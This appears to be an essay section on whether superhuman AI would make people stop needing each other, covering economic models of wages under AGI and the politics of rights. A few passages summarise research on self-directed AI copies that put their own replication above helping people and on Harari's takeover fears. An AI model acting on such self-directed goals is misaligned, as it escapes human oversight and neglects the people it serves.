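Divya Siddarth and Kelsie Nabben, who study the social effects of technology, object to the goal itself. They describe two ideas of autonomy that are popular among technologists. AI enthusiasts promise freedom from need, because machines will do the work and make the decisions, and people will get good outcomes without doing much. Blockchain enthusiasts promise freedom from control. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, with nobody in charge. People can attach "smart contracts" to it, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, so two strangers can make a deal without trusting each other or going to a bank.

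Siddarth and Nabben think people who had an almost all-knowing decision-maker would find it laughable to keep governing themselves. They would be free from toil but have little say in anything. Blockchain users keep their say in principle, but power often returns to whoever owns the most tokens or computing power. Automatic rules also leave little room for the slow process of listening to objections and changing one's mind.

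The failure of The DAO, an investment fund that ran on smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, supports them. In 2016 thousands of people put about $150 million into the fund, and an attacker used a flaw in its code to move about a third of the money into an account he controlled. Ethereum's users then argued over whether to honour the code or rewrite the record, and most chose to rewrite it. A system meant to make trust unnecessary ended up depending on people to resolve a dispute. A superhuman AI might have found the flaw first, but it couldn't have settled whether the users owed more to the code or to the investors.

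Siddarth and Nabben conclude that "meaningful independence only exists through interdependence". They are recommending that people preserve interdependence, not predicting that it will last. They say that it would be impossible in the worlds these technologists imagine, so they must think that technology could destroy it. Their argument relies heavily on the word "meaningful", which lets them deny that a person with machines and no neighbours is independent in the sense that counts. They don't defend that definition in much detail, though philosophers of relational autonomy have given better reasons for it.

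Someone who looks forward to self-sufficiency can answer that he is grateful to the people who brought him up and would now like to be able to leave. Getting free of a bad landlord or a bullying manager is meaningful enough to the person who does it. He can still join a choir, but he will never have to join one in order to eat.

This reply succeeds against the definition, but Siddarth and Nabben also point out that one person's autonomy can restrict another's. Suppose two households on a river have machines that supply everything they want, and cooling water from the upstream house kills the fish that the downstream family likes to watch. Neither household needs the other's work, but the downstream family still needs its neighbours to restrain themselves, and AI can't remove that need just by making more goods. It could estimate the cost of a different cooling system or propose a compromise,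 but the households would still have to accept somebody's answer about how much the fish matter. People who share land, air and laws would therefore remain interdependent in a limited way even if each of them could produce everything alone.

Siddarth and Nabben want developers to aim AI at helping people communicate and coordinate, and to let communities contribute to how systems are designed and trained. They also favour worker cooperatives, unions of people who supply data, and voting systems that count people instead of tokens. Some of these proposals would survive superhuman AI better than others. A cooperative has little bargaining power if nobody needs its members' labour, and a data union has none if AI can learn without its members' data. One vote per person is the most durable proposal because it doesn't depend on anybody's usefulness, provided the machines' owners accept the result.

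### What the word "superhuman" leaves out

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks people concede too much by calling AI "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recalls asking the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at a conference in September 2023 how a machine with no self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could be superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She shares his concern about putting unreliable AI in charge of weapons and infrastructure. But she thinks one can make that case without the word "superhuman", which she believes encourages people to see their own feelings and choices as unimportant extras.

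Vallor's point is about terminology and doesn't make the economic forecast any less likely. If everyone started saying "high-performance AI" tomorrow, the programmer who can replace the teacher's chemistry lessons for almost nothing would still have no reason to pay her. Machines have also become far more capable since Vallor wrote, though she could reply that they have only become faster or more accurate at more things.

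Harari agrees with her that intelligence and consciousness are different. Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial*, a Romanian report on his 2026 interview with *The Economist*, quotes him as defining consciousness as the capacity to suffer and denying that current AI has it. But this doesn't reassure him. In *Homo Deus* he argued that armies and companies need intelligence but can manage without consciousness. For example, a taxi passenger wants to get to the station and gains nothing if the driver enjoys the sunset on the way.

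Vallor's objection is most useful against the tempting conclusions in the table above. If a person is valuable because she can love, suffer and take responsibility, then losing her job to a machine doesn't make her worth less. Like Kant's appeal to dignity, this is a reason to protect people whom nobody needs, but it isn't evidence that governments will.

Her argument does have a consequence for friendship. The teacher wants her oldest friend to be glad to see her, and a machine that feels nothing can't be glad, however well it imitates gladness. A self-sufficient man might reply that he doesn't care whether anyone is glad to see him as long as the conversation is good, and some people probably don't care. He could add that Vallor's confident statement was about the AI of 2024, and that a later system might have feelings. If one did, people might lose even this reason for needing other humans,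 though that AI would have interests of its own and would no longer be merely a tool for independence.

### Does useful AI need people?

In a December 2025 talk at the Columbia Data Science Institute, the economist Glen Weyl, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that people are already part of superintelligent systems. He counts markets, democracies, corporations and religious communities as superintelligent because they can do things that no individual can. Smith's woollen coat would be a good example, because no single person knows how to do all the work behind it. Weyl wants engineers to treat AI as another way of connecting people. Two weeks earlier, he had told an audience at Harvard that digital systems separated from people are dangerous, because they lack the feedback that keeps them stable, and useless, because they aren't part of how people produce things.

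Weyl's redefinition of superintelligence is harmless unless someone uses it to settle whether people would still need each other. A corporation outperforms any individual by making thousands of people rely on each other. An AI that designed and built aircraft alone would have the same output as an aircraft company but would make people rely on each other less. Someone who expects individuals to become self-sufficient can therefore accept that markets are superintelligent in Weyl's sense and reply that their prediction is about AI that works alone.

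Weyl's claim that AI apart from people wouldn't be useful is a prediction, and his own example is a good test of it. The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports that he pointed to *kaizen*, the Japanese practice of continuous improvement that spread after the Second World War. Managers gave factory workers selected information about the whole production process, which they used to improve their own part. At Toyota, for instance, a worker who noticed a badly fitting door could pull a cord to stop the line. Weyl stressed that nobody can teach every worker everything about making a car, so managers have to guess which facts matter most.

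Kaizen works because managers can't see what happens at each station and workers can't learn how the whole factory runs. An AI with a camera at every station and a model of the entire plant would have neither limit. It wouldn't have to choose what to tell each worker, and if robots had replaced the workers, it wouldn't have to tell them anything. While robots remain clumsy, workers will still notice problems such as a loose bolt's rattle, and AI may even improve kaizen. But the example is no reason to think people would have a place in a factory that could run without them.

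Chess supports Weyl's argument less well. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a person and a computer together could play better than a computer alone. Programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play better than any person from the rules alone, without studying human games. Weyl might answer that chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, whereas people disagree about what would count as winning in politics or family life. This is right, and it suggests that AI depends on people less for doing things than for deciding which things to do.

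His political examples fit this description better. In Taiwan, civic groups and the government have used software called Polis to find common ground on divisive subjects. People vote on short statements, the software groups those who vote alike, and everyone can see which statements win support in every group. Community Notes, on the social network X, works similarly. A correction appears under a post only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Since 2025 X has let AI programs write notes, but people still rate them, so raters would be needed even if AI wrote every note.

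AI could probably predict many of the raters' votes, and institutions might then stop asking for them, as Harari fears. But correctly predicting that someone would give permission is not the same as getting it. If the teacher's neighbour takes her bicycle because he knows she would have said yes, she can reasonably complain that he should have asked. In a democracy, votes show what people want and also authorise somebody to act. AI that needs no human input could make the information redundant, but it can't give the authorisation on the voters' behalf unless they first agree to let it and can later withdraw that agreement.

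Weyl also emphasises *common knowledge*, which exists when everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", every spectator can see that the emperor is naked, but nothing changes until a child laughs and they all realise that the others see it too. Weyl thinks that China's paid commenters, who flood social media with distractions, work by preventing common knowledge from forming.

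A man with a farm, a robot and no interest in politics may have no use for common knowledge until the company behind his robot raises its prices or begins reading his letters. Protesting alone would achieve little, and a million customers could do something only if each expected the rest to join in. They might find it hard to know whether others would join if they had spent years talking mainly to the company's AI. So the argument gives self-sufficient people a reason to stay in touch with each other, mostly to protect themselves against their supplier, but it doesn't show that they will.

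### An AI that serves everyone

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, wants to build superintelligence and keep it under control. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems that are very capable in particular fields, such as medicine or energy, but have limited autonomy and always remain subordinate to people. He says they should support human roles, not take them away. He also wants everyone to have a cheap AI companion that helps with learning and daily chores, "push[es] back" when that is in the user's interest, and supports human connection without replacing it.

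Suleyman was launching a product team as well as a philosophy. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) presents the announcement as Microsoft's attempt to catch up in an expensive race after renegotiating its deal with OpenAI. Weyl also works for Microsoft, and Siddarth did when she and Nabben wrote their essay. These ties don't make any of them wrong, but a seller's promise of restraint warrants more caution than a critic's argument. Suleyman did accept a tradeoff. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes him calling accelerating at all costs a "crazy suicide mission" and reports that the company will put human control ahead of maximum capability.

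Suleyman's design goal is a recommendation, although he writes largely in the future tense and it can read like a forecast. He admits that no developer, researcher or policy expert he has met can explain reassuringly how to guarantee that a constantly improving system stays safe, and that less careful developers may be able to move faster. His plan therefore needs companies and governments to cooperate, which is a form of interdependence he can't build into a product.

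Even fully successful limits on AI might not preserve much interdependence. Suleyman's limits on AI autonomy would protect people from AI that acts against them, but Dan Williams worries about obedient tools that serve them too well. Restricting each system to one field wouldn't help either. With one AI for medicine, another for law and a third for lesson plans, the teacher would need the doctor, the lawyer and the colleague as little as she would with a single AI that did everything.

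Suleyman's medical example is a Microsoft test of its diagnostic system on difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He reports that the system solved 85 per cent of them, against about 20 per cent for human doctors, and ordered cheaper tests. But the researchers didn't let the doctors consult colleagues, textbooks or search engines, which cut them off from cognitive interdependence. A hospital team would surely do better than 20 per cent. If the AI still outperformed the team, though, Suleyman would need to explain which human roles it was supporting, and why a patient would wait three weeks to see the people in those roles.

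The individualist's best reply to Suleyman is that a cheap, capable and obedient AI for everyone is what self-sufficient people would require. Suppose such a person tells his AI companion that he doesn't want to see anybody. If it obeys, it does nothing for human connection. If it keeps urging him to phone his sister, that may be good for him, but a company has then decided how millions of customers ought to live. A friend who nags him to call isn't the same kind of threat, since she speaks only for herself and he has other friends who will tell him he needn't.

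### Who would understand, and who would own

Suleyman and Harari discussed the subject in London in August 2026. Microsoft published the conversation that November in The Humanist Review of AI's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026). According to the Romanian article *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI*, which relies on coverage by Times Now, Harari's greatest fear was that people would lose the ability to understand their world. He suggested that within five to twenty years AI might create forms of finance, government and science that no human could understand, while cities and businesses carried on much as usual. Suleyman was more hopeful, pointing to humanity's record of adapting and to what AI might do for medicine, materials and the production of resources.

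Harari compared people in that future to cows, whose lives depend on agricultural markets they can't conceive of. He had used the same image in his *Economist* interview, where he said that cows and chickens "have no idea that finance even exists" (quoted in Mint's *Harari's warning*). Most people don't understand finance now either, which is tolerable because other people do. The teacher couldn't explain how her pension fund hedges against inflation, but somebody at the fund can, a regulator can question him, and a journalist can explain the answer to her. In the system Harari describes, that chain of people ends at a machine whose answers none of them can check.

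That would be a loss of cognitive interdependence as well as autonomy. It also bears on Suleyman's promise to keep humans in the driving seat. Antena 3 reports Harari's example of a soldier who still pulls the trigger while AI increasingly chooses the target. The soldier keeps formal control, but he has only seconds to question a recommendation based on more information than he could read in a lifetime. A subordinate AI could leave people with only this kind of formal control over everything.

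AI might also explain itself well, perhaps better than pension managers do. The teacher could ask as many questions as she liked without feeling stupid. She would still want a way to tell a true explanation from a merely reassuring one, such as asking a rival AI or a person with nothing to gain from deceiving her. Harari doesn't show that such checks are impossible, and he told *The Economist* that an AI takeover was not inevitable.

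Another weakness of the cow comparison is that farmers feed cows because they profit from them. Even though any one cow is replaceable, it is in a better bargaining position than a person nobody has a use for. The comparison therefore illustrates the threat that people will matter only collectively, but it is little help in understanding what happens to people who have stopped being useful altogether.

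Harari accepted Suleyman's prediction of abundance but asked who would control it and how they would distribute it. In his 2025 statement, Suleyman promises AI that "always works for all of us", but he offers no plan for ownership. A company can build a system that obeys its customers, stays within its limits and cures their diseases, and still be free to decide who can be a customer.

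## Would people still trade with each other? Economic models, 2019 to 2026

People who own no part of the AI could still buy what it produces if they had something to sell. Marc Andreessen thinks they always will have something to sell, because of *comparative advantage*. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than other producers do. Trade can therefore be worthwhile even for someone who is worse at making everything. Economists have begun to test this idea with models of an economy full of very capable AI. Most of these models also assume capable robots, so their "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) does physical as well as cognitive work.

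In 2019 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo described past automation as a contest in which machines took over old tasks while new tasks, such as selling digital advertising, which did not exist in 1950, created work for people. If AGI can do each new task as soon as anyone thinks of it, new tasks no longer create work for people, and only comparative advantage is left to protect workers.

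### Why a worse worker can still find work

Suppose the chemistry teacher can also design circuits, though not very well, and that AI is better than she is at both jobs.

| | Lessons | or circuit designs | Designs given up for each lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, with one unit of computing | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Teacher, in one hour | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

An AI has 100 units of computing, teachers have 100 hours, and pupils want 200 lessons. If the AI gives the lessons, it uses 20 units on them and makes 3,200 designs with the rest. The teachers make another 100 designs, for a total of 3,300. If the teachers give the lessons instead, the AI can make 4,000 designs. The pupils still get their 200 lessons, and there are 700 more designs.

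So the teacher has work as long as computing is scarce and has a more valuable use than teaching. If everyone already had all the designs they wanted and 20 units of computing sat idle, the AI could teach without giving up any designs that people wanted. The example also leaves out the cost of employing her. If somebody has to check her lessons for mistakes, or her classroom could hold servers, an employer might do better without her even though she still has a comparative advantage.

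Her pay has a limit too. Nobody will give her more for an hour's work than it would cost to have the AI do the same work:

wage ≤ units of computing needed × price of a unit

If an hour of her teaching would take the AI 5 units at $2 each, she can't charge more than $10. If better software cuts the requirement to 0.1 units, the most she can charge falls to 20 cents, even though she teaches as well as before. She has a comparative advantage in teaching in both cases, but 20 cents for an hour's work wouldn't pay for lunch.

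The ceiling would return to $10 if the price of computing rose to $100 a unit. Much of the argument about wages concerns whether the price would rise that far.

### Does scarce computing protect wages?

The economics writer Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that people might still have well-paid work even where AI is better at it. In his example, the same amount of computing could provide either a doctor's appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The AI should therefore do the engineering and the human doctor should see the patient, even though the AI's appointment would be worth five times as much. Readers objected that computing would become extremely cheap. Smith answered that a richer society would also want more from AI, so the cost of using it for anything but its best uses would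 keep rising "without limit". He thought that people in a society with an average income of $10 million might happily pay $300 for a haircut.

His answer shows that computing will always have some other use, but not that the price of a unit will rise. If there were a thousand times as many units and each was worth a tenth as much, computing would be worth a hundred times as much in total, but the teacher's ceiling would have fallen by 90 per cent.

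When Noah Smith reposted the essay two years later, he stressed that he had only called good wages possible. They depend on a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Computing is such a limit, but energy and land aren't, because people need them too. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but they were still replaced because city land and their keepers' time had become worth more in other uses. Smith therefore favours some legal limit on how much land and energy data centres can take. In the original essay, he had doubted that governments would need to step in, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. That rising cost is good evidence that computing is hard to expand today, but weaker evidence about a time when AI and robots could build the factories.

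Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, began with the scarce land. In his model, output depends on technology (*A*), labour (*L*), capital such as roads and factories (*K*) and land (*W*):

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*, where *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

Since AGI can do whatever a worker does, running more copies has the same effect as adding workers. If the exponents are 0.5 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.2 for land, and AGI increases labour a hundredfold while nothing else changes, wages fall by 90 per cent. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages fall by 60 per cent, because the amount of land stays the same. Technology would then have to become two and a half times as productive to return wages to their original level.

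Barnett thinks it may well do so for many years, but he expects innovation to run into physical limits eventually. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because starvation reduced the number of workers until pay recovered. With AGI, wages could stay below that level, because a machine that needs less energy than a person can keep working for less than the price of a person's food.

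He guesses that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The argument about physical limits does little to support either figure. A century of 1 per cent growth multiplies productivity by only 2.7, and even if AGI made growth much faster, nobody knows how soon that growth would stop. The 20-year guess depends mainly on whether AGI multiplies faster than roads, factories and useful inventions, and his model can't show whether it will.

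Barnett is right that comparative advantage implies people would have something to do, but not that they could live on the pay, and Smith largely concedes this. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether governments would stop data centres from outbidding people for land and power.

### Restrepo's economy without bottlenecks

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumed that some finite amount of computing can do any job, including physical and social work, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. (Restrepo, who teaches at Yale, sits on an economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.) He divided work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work*, such as growing food, producing energy and keeping order, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. *Supplementary work*, which he suggests might include crafts, hospitality and academic economics, doesn't have to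 expand.

His first result is that AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, even though comparative advantage might seem to leave people a few specialities of their own. Suppose people did all the policing and AI did everything else. The rest of the economy would keep doubling while the amount of policing stayed the same, until the lack of police held everything back. AI would have to do some policing too, though human officers could go on working beside it.

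A worker's pay then depends on how much computing she saves. If an hour of the teacher's lessons would take AI 5 units of computing and an hour of calming a frightened class would take 20, she should specialise in calming classes, where she could earn up to $40 an hour at $2 a unit. If nobody uses AI for this work, she earns less than $40, because AI would take over once her pay reached the cost of replacing her.

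In Restrepo's basic model, the price of computing settles at a constant level, so wages stop rising while output continues to grow. This conflicts with Smith's idea that the price would rise forever. Restrepo also considered an economy in which AI does the science. If computing grew by 10 per cent a year and new ideas became harder to find at a particular rate (β = 2 in his model), technology would grow by 5 per cent a year and output by 15 per cent. His equations imply that wages would rise with technology, by 5 per cent a year, so workers could become much richer while their share of total income shrank towards zero.

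Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI. If they didn't, some could set up a zone without AGI, produce as before and earn their old wages. In *Discussion*, a comment on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that this makes workers safe, because the argument compares full automation with none, while today's economy is somewhere in between. Workers could still lose in moving from today's economy to full automation. They also point out that materials such as rare earths might limit growth. Restrepo admits that his argument fails if the zone has to compete with AGI for scarce resources, as would happen with Barnett's land.

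The timing is very uncertain. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together manage about 10^21. On those figures, eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of the computers, so labour's share would take a long time to disappear. But AI may need far less computing than a brain does for the same job, as a pocket calculator does for long division. Wages adjust gradually if computing is what holds automation back, but if a new program suddenly automates the last of someone's tasks, her pay drops at once.

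### Selling to machines and needing people

Suppose the teacher cleans filters in a data centre and buys her food, clothes and medical care from the company that owns it. Millions of others do the same. They all have jobs and they all trade, but only with the company. If the other workers vanished, her wages and shopping would stay roughly the same. In Smith's example, the patient needs the human doctor because the AI is too busy with engineering. An economist who counted jobs would see little difference between the two cases.

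In an ordinary economy one person's work makes another's more productive, which is why specialisation tied people together for Adam Smith and Durkheim. In Restrepo's model, once AI can do all the bottleneck work, total output is the sum of what computing adds and what people add, so the wage of someone who works alongside AI doesn't depend on how many other people work. If labour earned 1 per cent of income and half of workers stopped, output would fall by only about half a per cent. Restrepo writes that today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but that in an AGI world "we would not be missed". The exception is supplementary work that AI doesn't do. For example, a cook and a waiter in a restaurant staffed by people could still make each other more productive.

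People might also need each other because they have nothing to sell to the AI economy. If they couldn't afford its products, they could still grow food for one another, teach one another and nurse the sick, much as in Restrepo's zone, provided they still had land to use.

### When human firms survive

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, builds its model around firms, so it does include people who need each other's skills. Its example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Each coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and each writer scores the reverse. A firm needs both skills, and weakness in either limits it. A team of coders has a competence of only 1.8, while an even mixture of coders and writers has 5. Coders who work only with each other earn 1.49 each, in units where running one copy of the AI costs 1. When the writers join them,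 they earn 4.13, although nobody has become better at coding. By the measure in the opening section, each coder's dependence on the writers is the difference, 2.64.

Firms stop growing when the trouble of working together outweighs the gain from dividing up the work. In this model, that happens at six people. Adding a coordinator who is bad at both coding and writing but helps the others work together raises the best size to seven.

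Imas and colleagues then add AI that anyone can copy. They separately vary its competence (its skill at the tasks) and its coordination (how well copies work together as their number grows). Their model has two markets, a very large one and a small one where demand is soon met.

| Version of the AI | Which firms operate | What happens to the people |
|---|---|---|
| None | Human firms | Specialists earn 4.15 and coordinators 2.41 |
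| At least as good as the average person | Human and AI firms | All keep their jobs; pay falls to 2.90 and 1.30 |
| Better than anyone at the tasks, but not at coordinating | Human teams in the small market, coordinators working with AI in the large one | Specialists earn 0.39 and coordinators 0.48 |
| Coordinates so well that bigger firms are always more productive | One giant AI firm in the large market, human and mixed firms in the small one | Specialists keep their jobs, some coordinators lose theirs |
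| Better at everything | One giant AI firm in the large market, specialists alongside AI firms in the small one | Specialists keep their jobs, coordinators lose theirs |

Human firms survive in this example mainly because a giant AI firm's advantage comes from its size, which is of little use in a small market, and because people will work for very little when they could get only 0.25 by staying at home. When Imas and colleagues raise that figure to 1, human firms become fragile. As the AI gets better at coordinating, these firms all disappear at about the same point, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs together. If the AI instead gets better at the tasks, it gradually replaces the specialists inside a mixed firm.

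People may keep working together even when they hardly need to. In the third row of the table, coders and writers still form human teams, but each earns only 0.39 and could get at least 0.25 without the others. A coder's dependence on the writers has therefore fallen from 2.64 to at most 0.14.

The numbers come from formulas that Imas and colleagues admit are somewhat ad hoc, and they say their scenarios aren't forecasts. They have some evidence that coordination is a weakness of AI, including tests in which teams of AI agents failed 41 to 87 per cent of their tasks. But the last row describes AI that has only just become better than people at everything. They don't consider what would happen to human jobs if AI kept improving, which is the case that matters most for whether people will need each other in the long run.

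### Paying for a person

In all these models, enough computing power can replace any worker. People would be more likely to keep trading with each other if buyers wanted a human to do the work, because improving the machines wouldn't make them better substitutes.

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), Korinek and Juelfs took seriously the possibility that labour would become economically redundant. In slides from the following year, they listed a preference for human providers among the objections to this idea, and called the resulting jobs "nostalgic". They also concluded that, as the value of labour fell, a planner who wanted the greatest total welfare would phase out work, starting with people who produce little and don't enjoy their jobs. That suggests some people might go on cutting hair or playing in bands mostly because they liked it.

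The economist Alex Imas, who co-wrote the paper about firms, predicts in *What will be scarce?* that spending and jobs will move into a "relational sector", as 40 per cent of American workers once moved off the farms. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this sector consists of goods and services whose value comes partly from having a human involved.

Restrepo doubts that the human touch is so hard to replace. He imagines an AI therapist that equals the world's best, never tires and knows its patient perfectly, and asks who would insist on a human instead. He also asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superhuman doctor because it lacked the human touch. Surely very few parents would. But his argument is strongest where the buyer wants a result, such as a healthy child. Thompson and colleagues give the opposite example of sport, where people pay to see humans struggle. A robot that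 ran 100 metres in four seconds wouldn't spoil the Olympic final, and chess fans still watch human champions whom a phone could beat.

*What will remain for people to do* adds moral limits, since people may think it wrong to let a machine do some tasks, perhaps including sentencing criminals. This could keep judges at work even if nobody preferred to be sentenced by a human.

A taste for human work doesn't guarantee enough jobs for everyone who wants one. The number of jobs depends on how people spend their money as they get richer. Suppose someone with an income of 100 spends 10 on services from other people. If her income rises to 1,000 and she still spends a tenth of it on them, the people who serve her get 100 between them. If she spends only half a per cent, they get 5, less than before. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes a similar point about horses, which people still keep for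 pleasure, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

Some experiments have tested this taste. Fortune (2026) describes a study by Imas and Kristóf Madarász in which people would pay roughly twice as much for a good when they learned that a random group of others couldn't buy it. In later work with Graelin Mandel, Imas found that this premium was much smaller if AI had helped make the product, because buyers saw AI-made things as easy to reproduce.

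These experiments measure the value of having something others can't have, which is different from the value of dealing with a person. A company could get the same premium by making one copy of an AI painting and deleting the file, if buyers believed no other copy could be made. The experiments support Keynes's view that some wants depend on being ahead of other people, but they are weaker evidence that buyers want contact with the painter.

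Other experiments come closer to measuring how much people value a human maker. In 2023 Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar reported that people valued art less when it was labeled as AI-made, even when they couldn't tell it apart from human work. Since the label alone made the difference, better AI wouldn't necessarily remove it. But sellers would have good reason to lie about who made what. None of these experiments can show what people who had grown up with superhuman AI would want, or what they would give up to get it.

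If the taste for human services lasts, people would keep dealing with strangers as well as with friends and family. Whether they still needed each other would depend on who could afford those services. If a teacher pays a barber, the barber pays a singer, and the singer pays the teacher for her daughter's chemistry lessons, each provides something another wants. If only the owners of AI can afford human services, everyone else would compete to serve them, and the owners could easily replace any worker they disliked.

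### Whether AI would need people

For now, machines depend on people to repair them. The English writer Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat us kindly because they would depend on us. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) turned his idea into a model of natural selection. Their AI systems belong to lineages whose members share software and equipment, so one fault can stop a whole lineage. "Aligned" copies spend some of their resources helping people, while "self-directed" copies spend everything on making more copies. After a shared failure, people may choose to restore the copies that helped them.

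A simplified example shows why a lineage of copies might benefit from keeping some of them helpful to people, as insurance against failure. In a normal year, each self-directed copy becomes three and each aligned copy becomes two. Every tenth year everything fails, and people restore only the aligned copies. A wholly self-directed lineage dies out in the tenth year. A wholly aligned lineage grows 512-fold over the ten years. Keeping 30 per cent of the copies aligned produces the most growth, about 2,300-fold.

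The insurance is easy to lose. In the same example, the most successful lineage would contain no aligned copies if a quarter of the self-directed copies could restart themselves, or if people restored a quarter of them by mistake. Lo and Zhao add that a growing population of AI could spread people's limited help too thinly to matter. Even where selection favours some helpfulness, there may be too little for humans to survive. More reassuringly, AI that can't restore itself at all never eliminates people in their model, because it declines when they do.

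In his model, Restrepo counts maintaining infrastructure as bottleneck work, so on his assumptions machines would eventually do the repairs too. It is only a model, and today's engineers mostly restart whatever makes their employer money, whether or not it has been good for humanity.

As long as AI needed people, they would have some power over it, but that wouldn't make the teacher need the bus driver. They might instead need each other to find out which systems deserve restoring. Lo and Zhao point out that this checking takes effort, while everyone shares the benefit. Each person therefore does best by leaving it to others. Even if those who check get a little extra, checking continues only when enough people are already doing it. The teacher and strangers would depend on each other to keep checking, though all of them would be tempted to stop.

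## Would states and owners still need citizens? 2015 to 2026

Someone whose work has lost its value could still live well if the government taxed the owners of AI and gave her some of the money. The chemistry teacher and most people in her position would vote for that. How much the right to vote would protect them depends partly on why ordinary people got it.

### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

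On one view, people have rights because their rulers needed them. The American sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers built up their states mainly to fight wars. Wars required money and men, and the people who supplied them could ask for something in return, such as a parliament or, much later, a pension. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men who were too young to vote.

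Rulers also needed information. In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), the political scientist David Stasavage found that many early societies had councils that limited their rulers, especially where a ruler had few officials and couldn't tell how much his subjects produced. Chinese emperors had a bureaucracy that could estimate the harvest, so they had less reason to consult anyone. AI could give every government a better bureaucracy than the emperors had.

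But rulers can need people and still give them nothing. Slaveholders in the American South depended heavily on their slaves. Louisiana landowners depended on Black labour throughout the years when white politicians wrote a new constitution to exclude Black voters, and the number registered fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to fewer than 1,400 in 1904. Being needed mostly helps people who can refuse. Workers who can strike have power in Emerson's sense, but a slave who stopped working could expect a whipping.

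So mutual need has never been enough to secure rights. It is harder to say whether rights could last without that need, because no large country has ever been able to do without most of its people.

### The vote as a promise

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modelled part of this argument in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their model, a rich elite sets taxes, and the poor majority can revolt only in some years, such as after a lost war. In those years the elite would promise to share its wealth, but the majority wouldn't believe the promise, because it knows the payments would stop once the danger had passed. Giving the majority the vote solves this problem, because voters then set taxes every year and the elite can't easily take the vote back.

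Suppose a country's income is 100 a year, of which the majority gets 30 if the elite shares nothing. A revolt is possible in one year in four. It would destroy a fifth of the country's income for good, leaving the majority with all of the remaining 80 if the revolt succeeded and 10 if it failed. In a year when a revolt is possible, the elite could raise the majority's income to 70 at most. If the elite shared nothing in the other three years, the majority would average 40 a year. With the vote, the majority would get 55 every year.

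| Chance that a revolt would succeed | Average value of revolting to the majority | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52 | Extends the vote, since 40 won't prevent a revolt and 55 will |
| 40% | 38 | Pays in dangerous years but doesn't extend the vote |
| 20% | 24 | Pays nothing, since the majority would rather keep its 30 |
| 0% | 10 | Pays nothing |

The elite can lose its reason to share power even while the threat remains. In this example, occasional payments are enough once the chance of success falls below about 43 per cent, and the elite needn't pay at all once it falls below about 29 per cent.

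In a country that already has the vote, the elite would need a coup to abolish it. A coup that returned everyone to the original division would raise the elite's income from 45 to 70. If strikes and disobedience then cost the elite 35 a year, it would end up with 35 and regret the coup. If AI did most of the work and the same resistance cost only 5, the elite would end up with 65. The vote is a reliable promise partly because people can reduce the elite's income if it breaks that promise, and superhuman AI could make that loss much smaller.

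Some evidence supports the model. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) studied the riots by English farm workers that preceded the Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote. They found that places near the riots were more likely to elect politicians who favoured reform. But fear of revolution doesn't explain why New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argued that many members of the British elite wanted a wider electorate because it would make politicians spend less on favours and more on things like clean water. An elite with its own machines could get clean water without widening the electorate.

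### What oil states show

A government funded by oil is the closest existing thing to one that doesn't need its people. Political scientists call it a *rentier state* because it collects rent on a resource and has little need to tax its citizens' work. In theory, people who pay no taxes have less influence over their rulers, who can use the oil money to keep the army and other important supporters loyal. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries and found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic.

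Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark can't show what oil did to Saudi Arabia, which wasn't a democracy before it found oil. They followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the harm began in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and started keeping most of the profits. If so, whether AI makes governments more authoritarian may depend heavily on who collects the profits from it.

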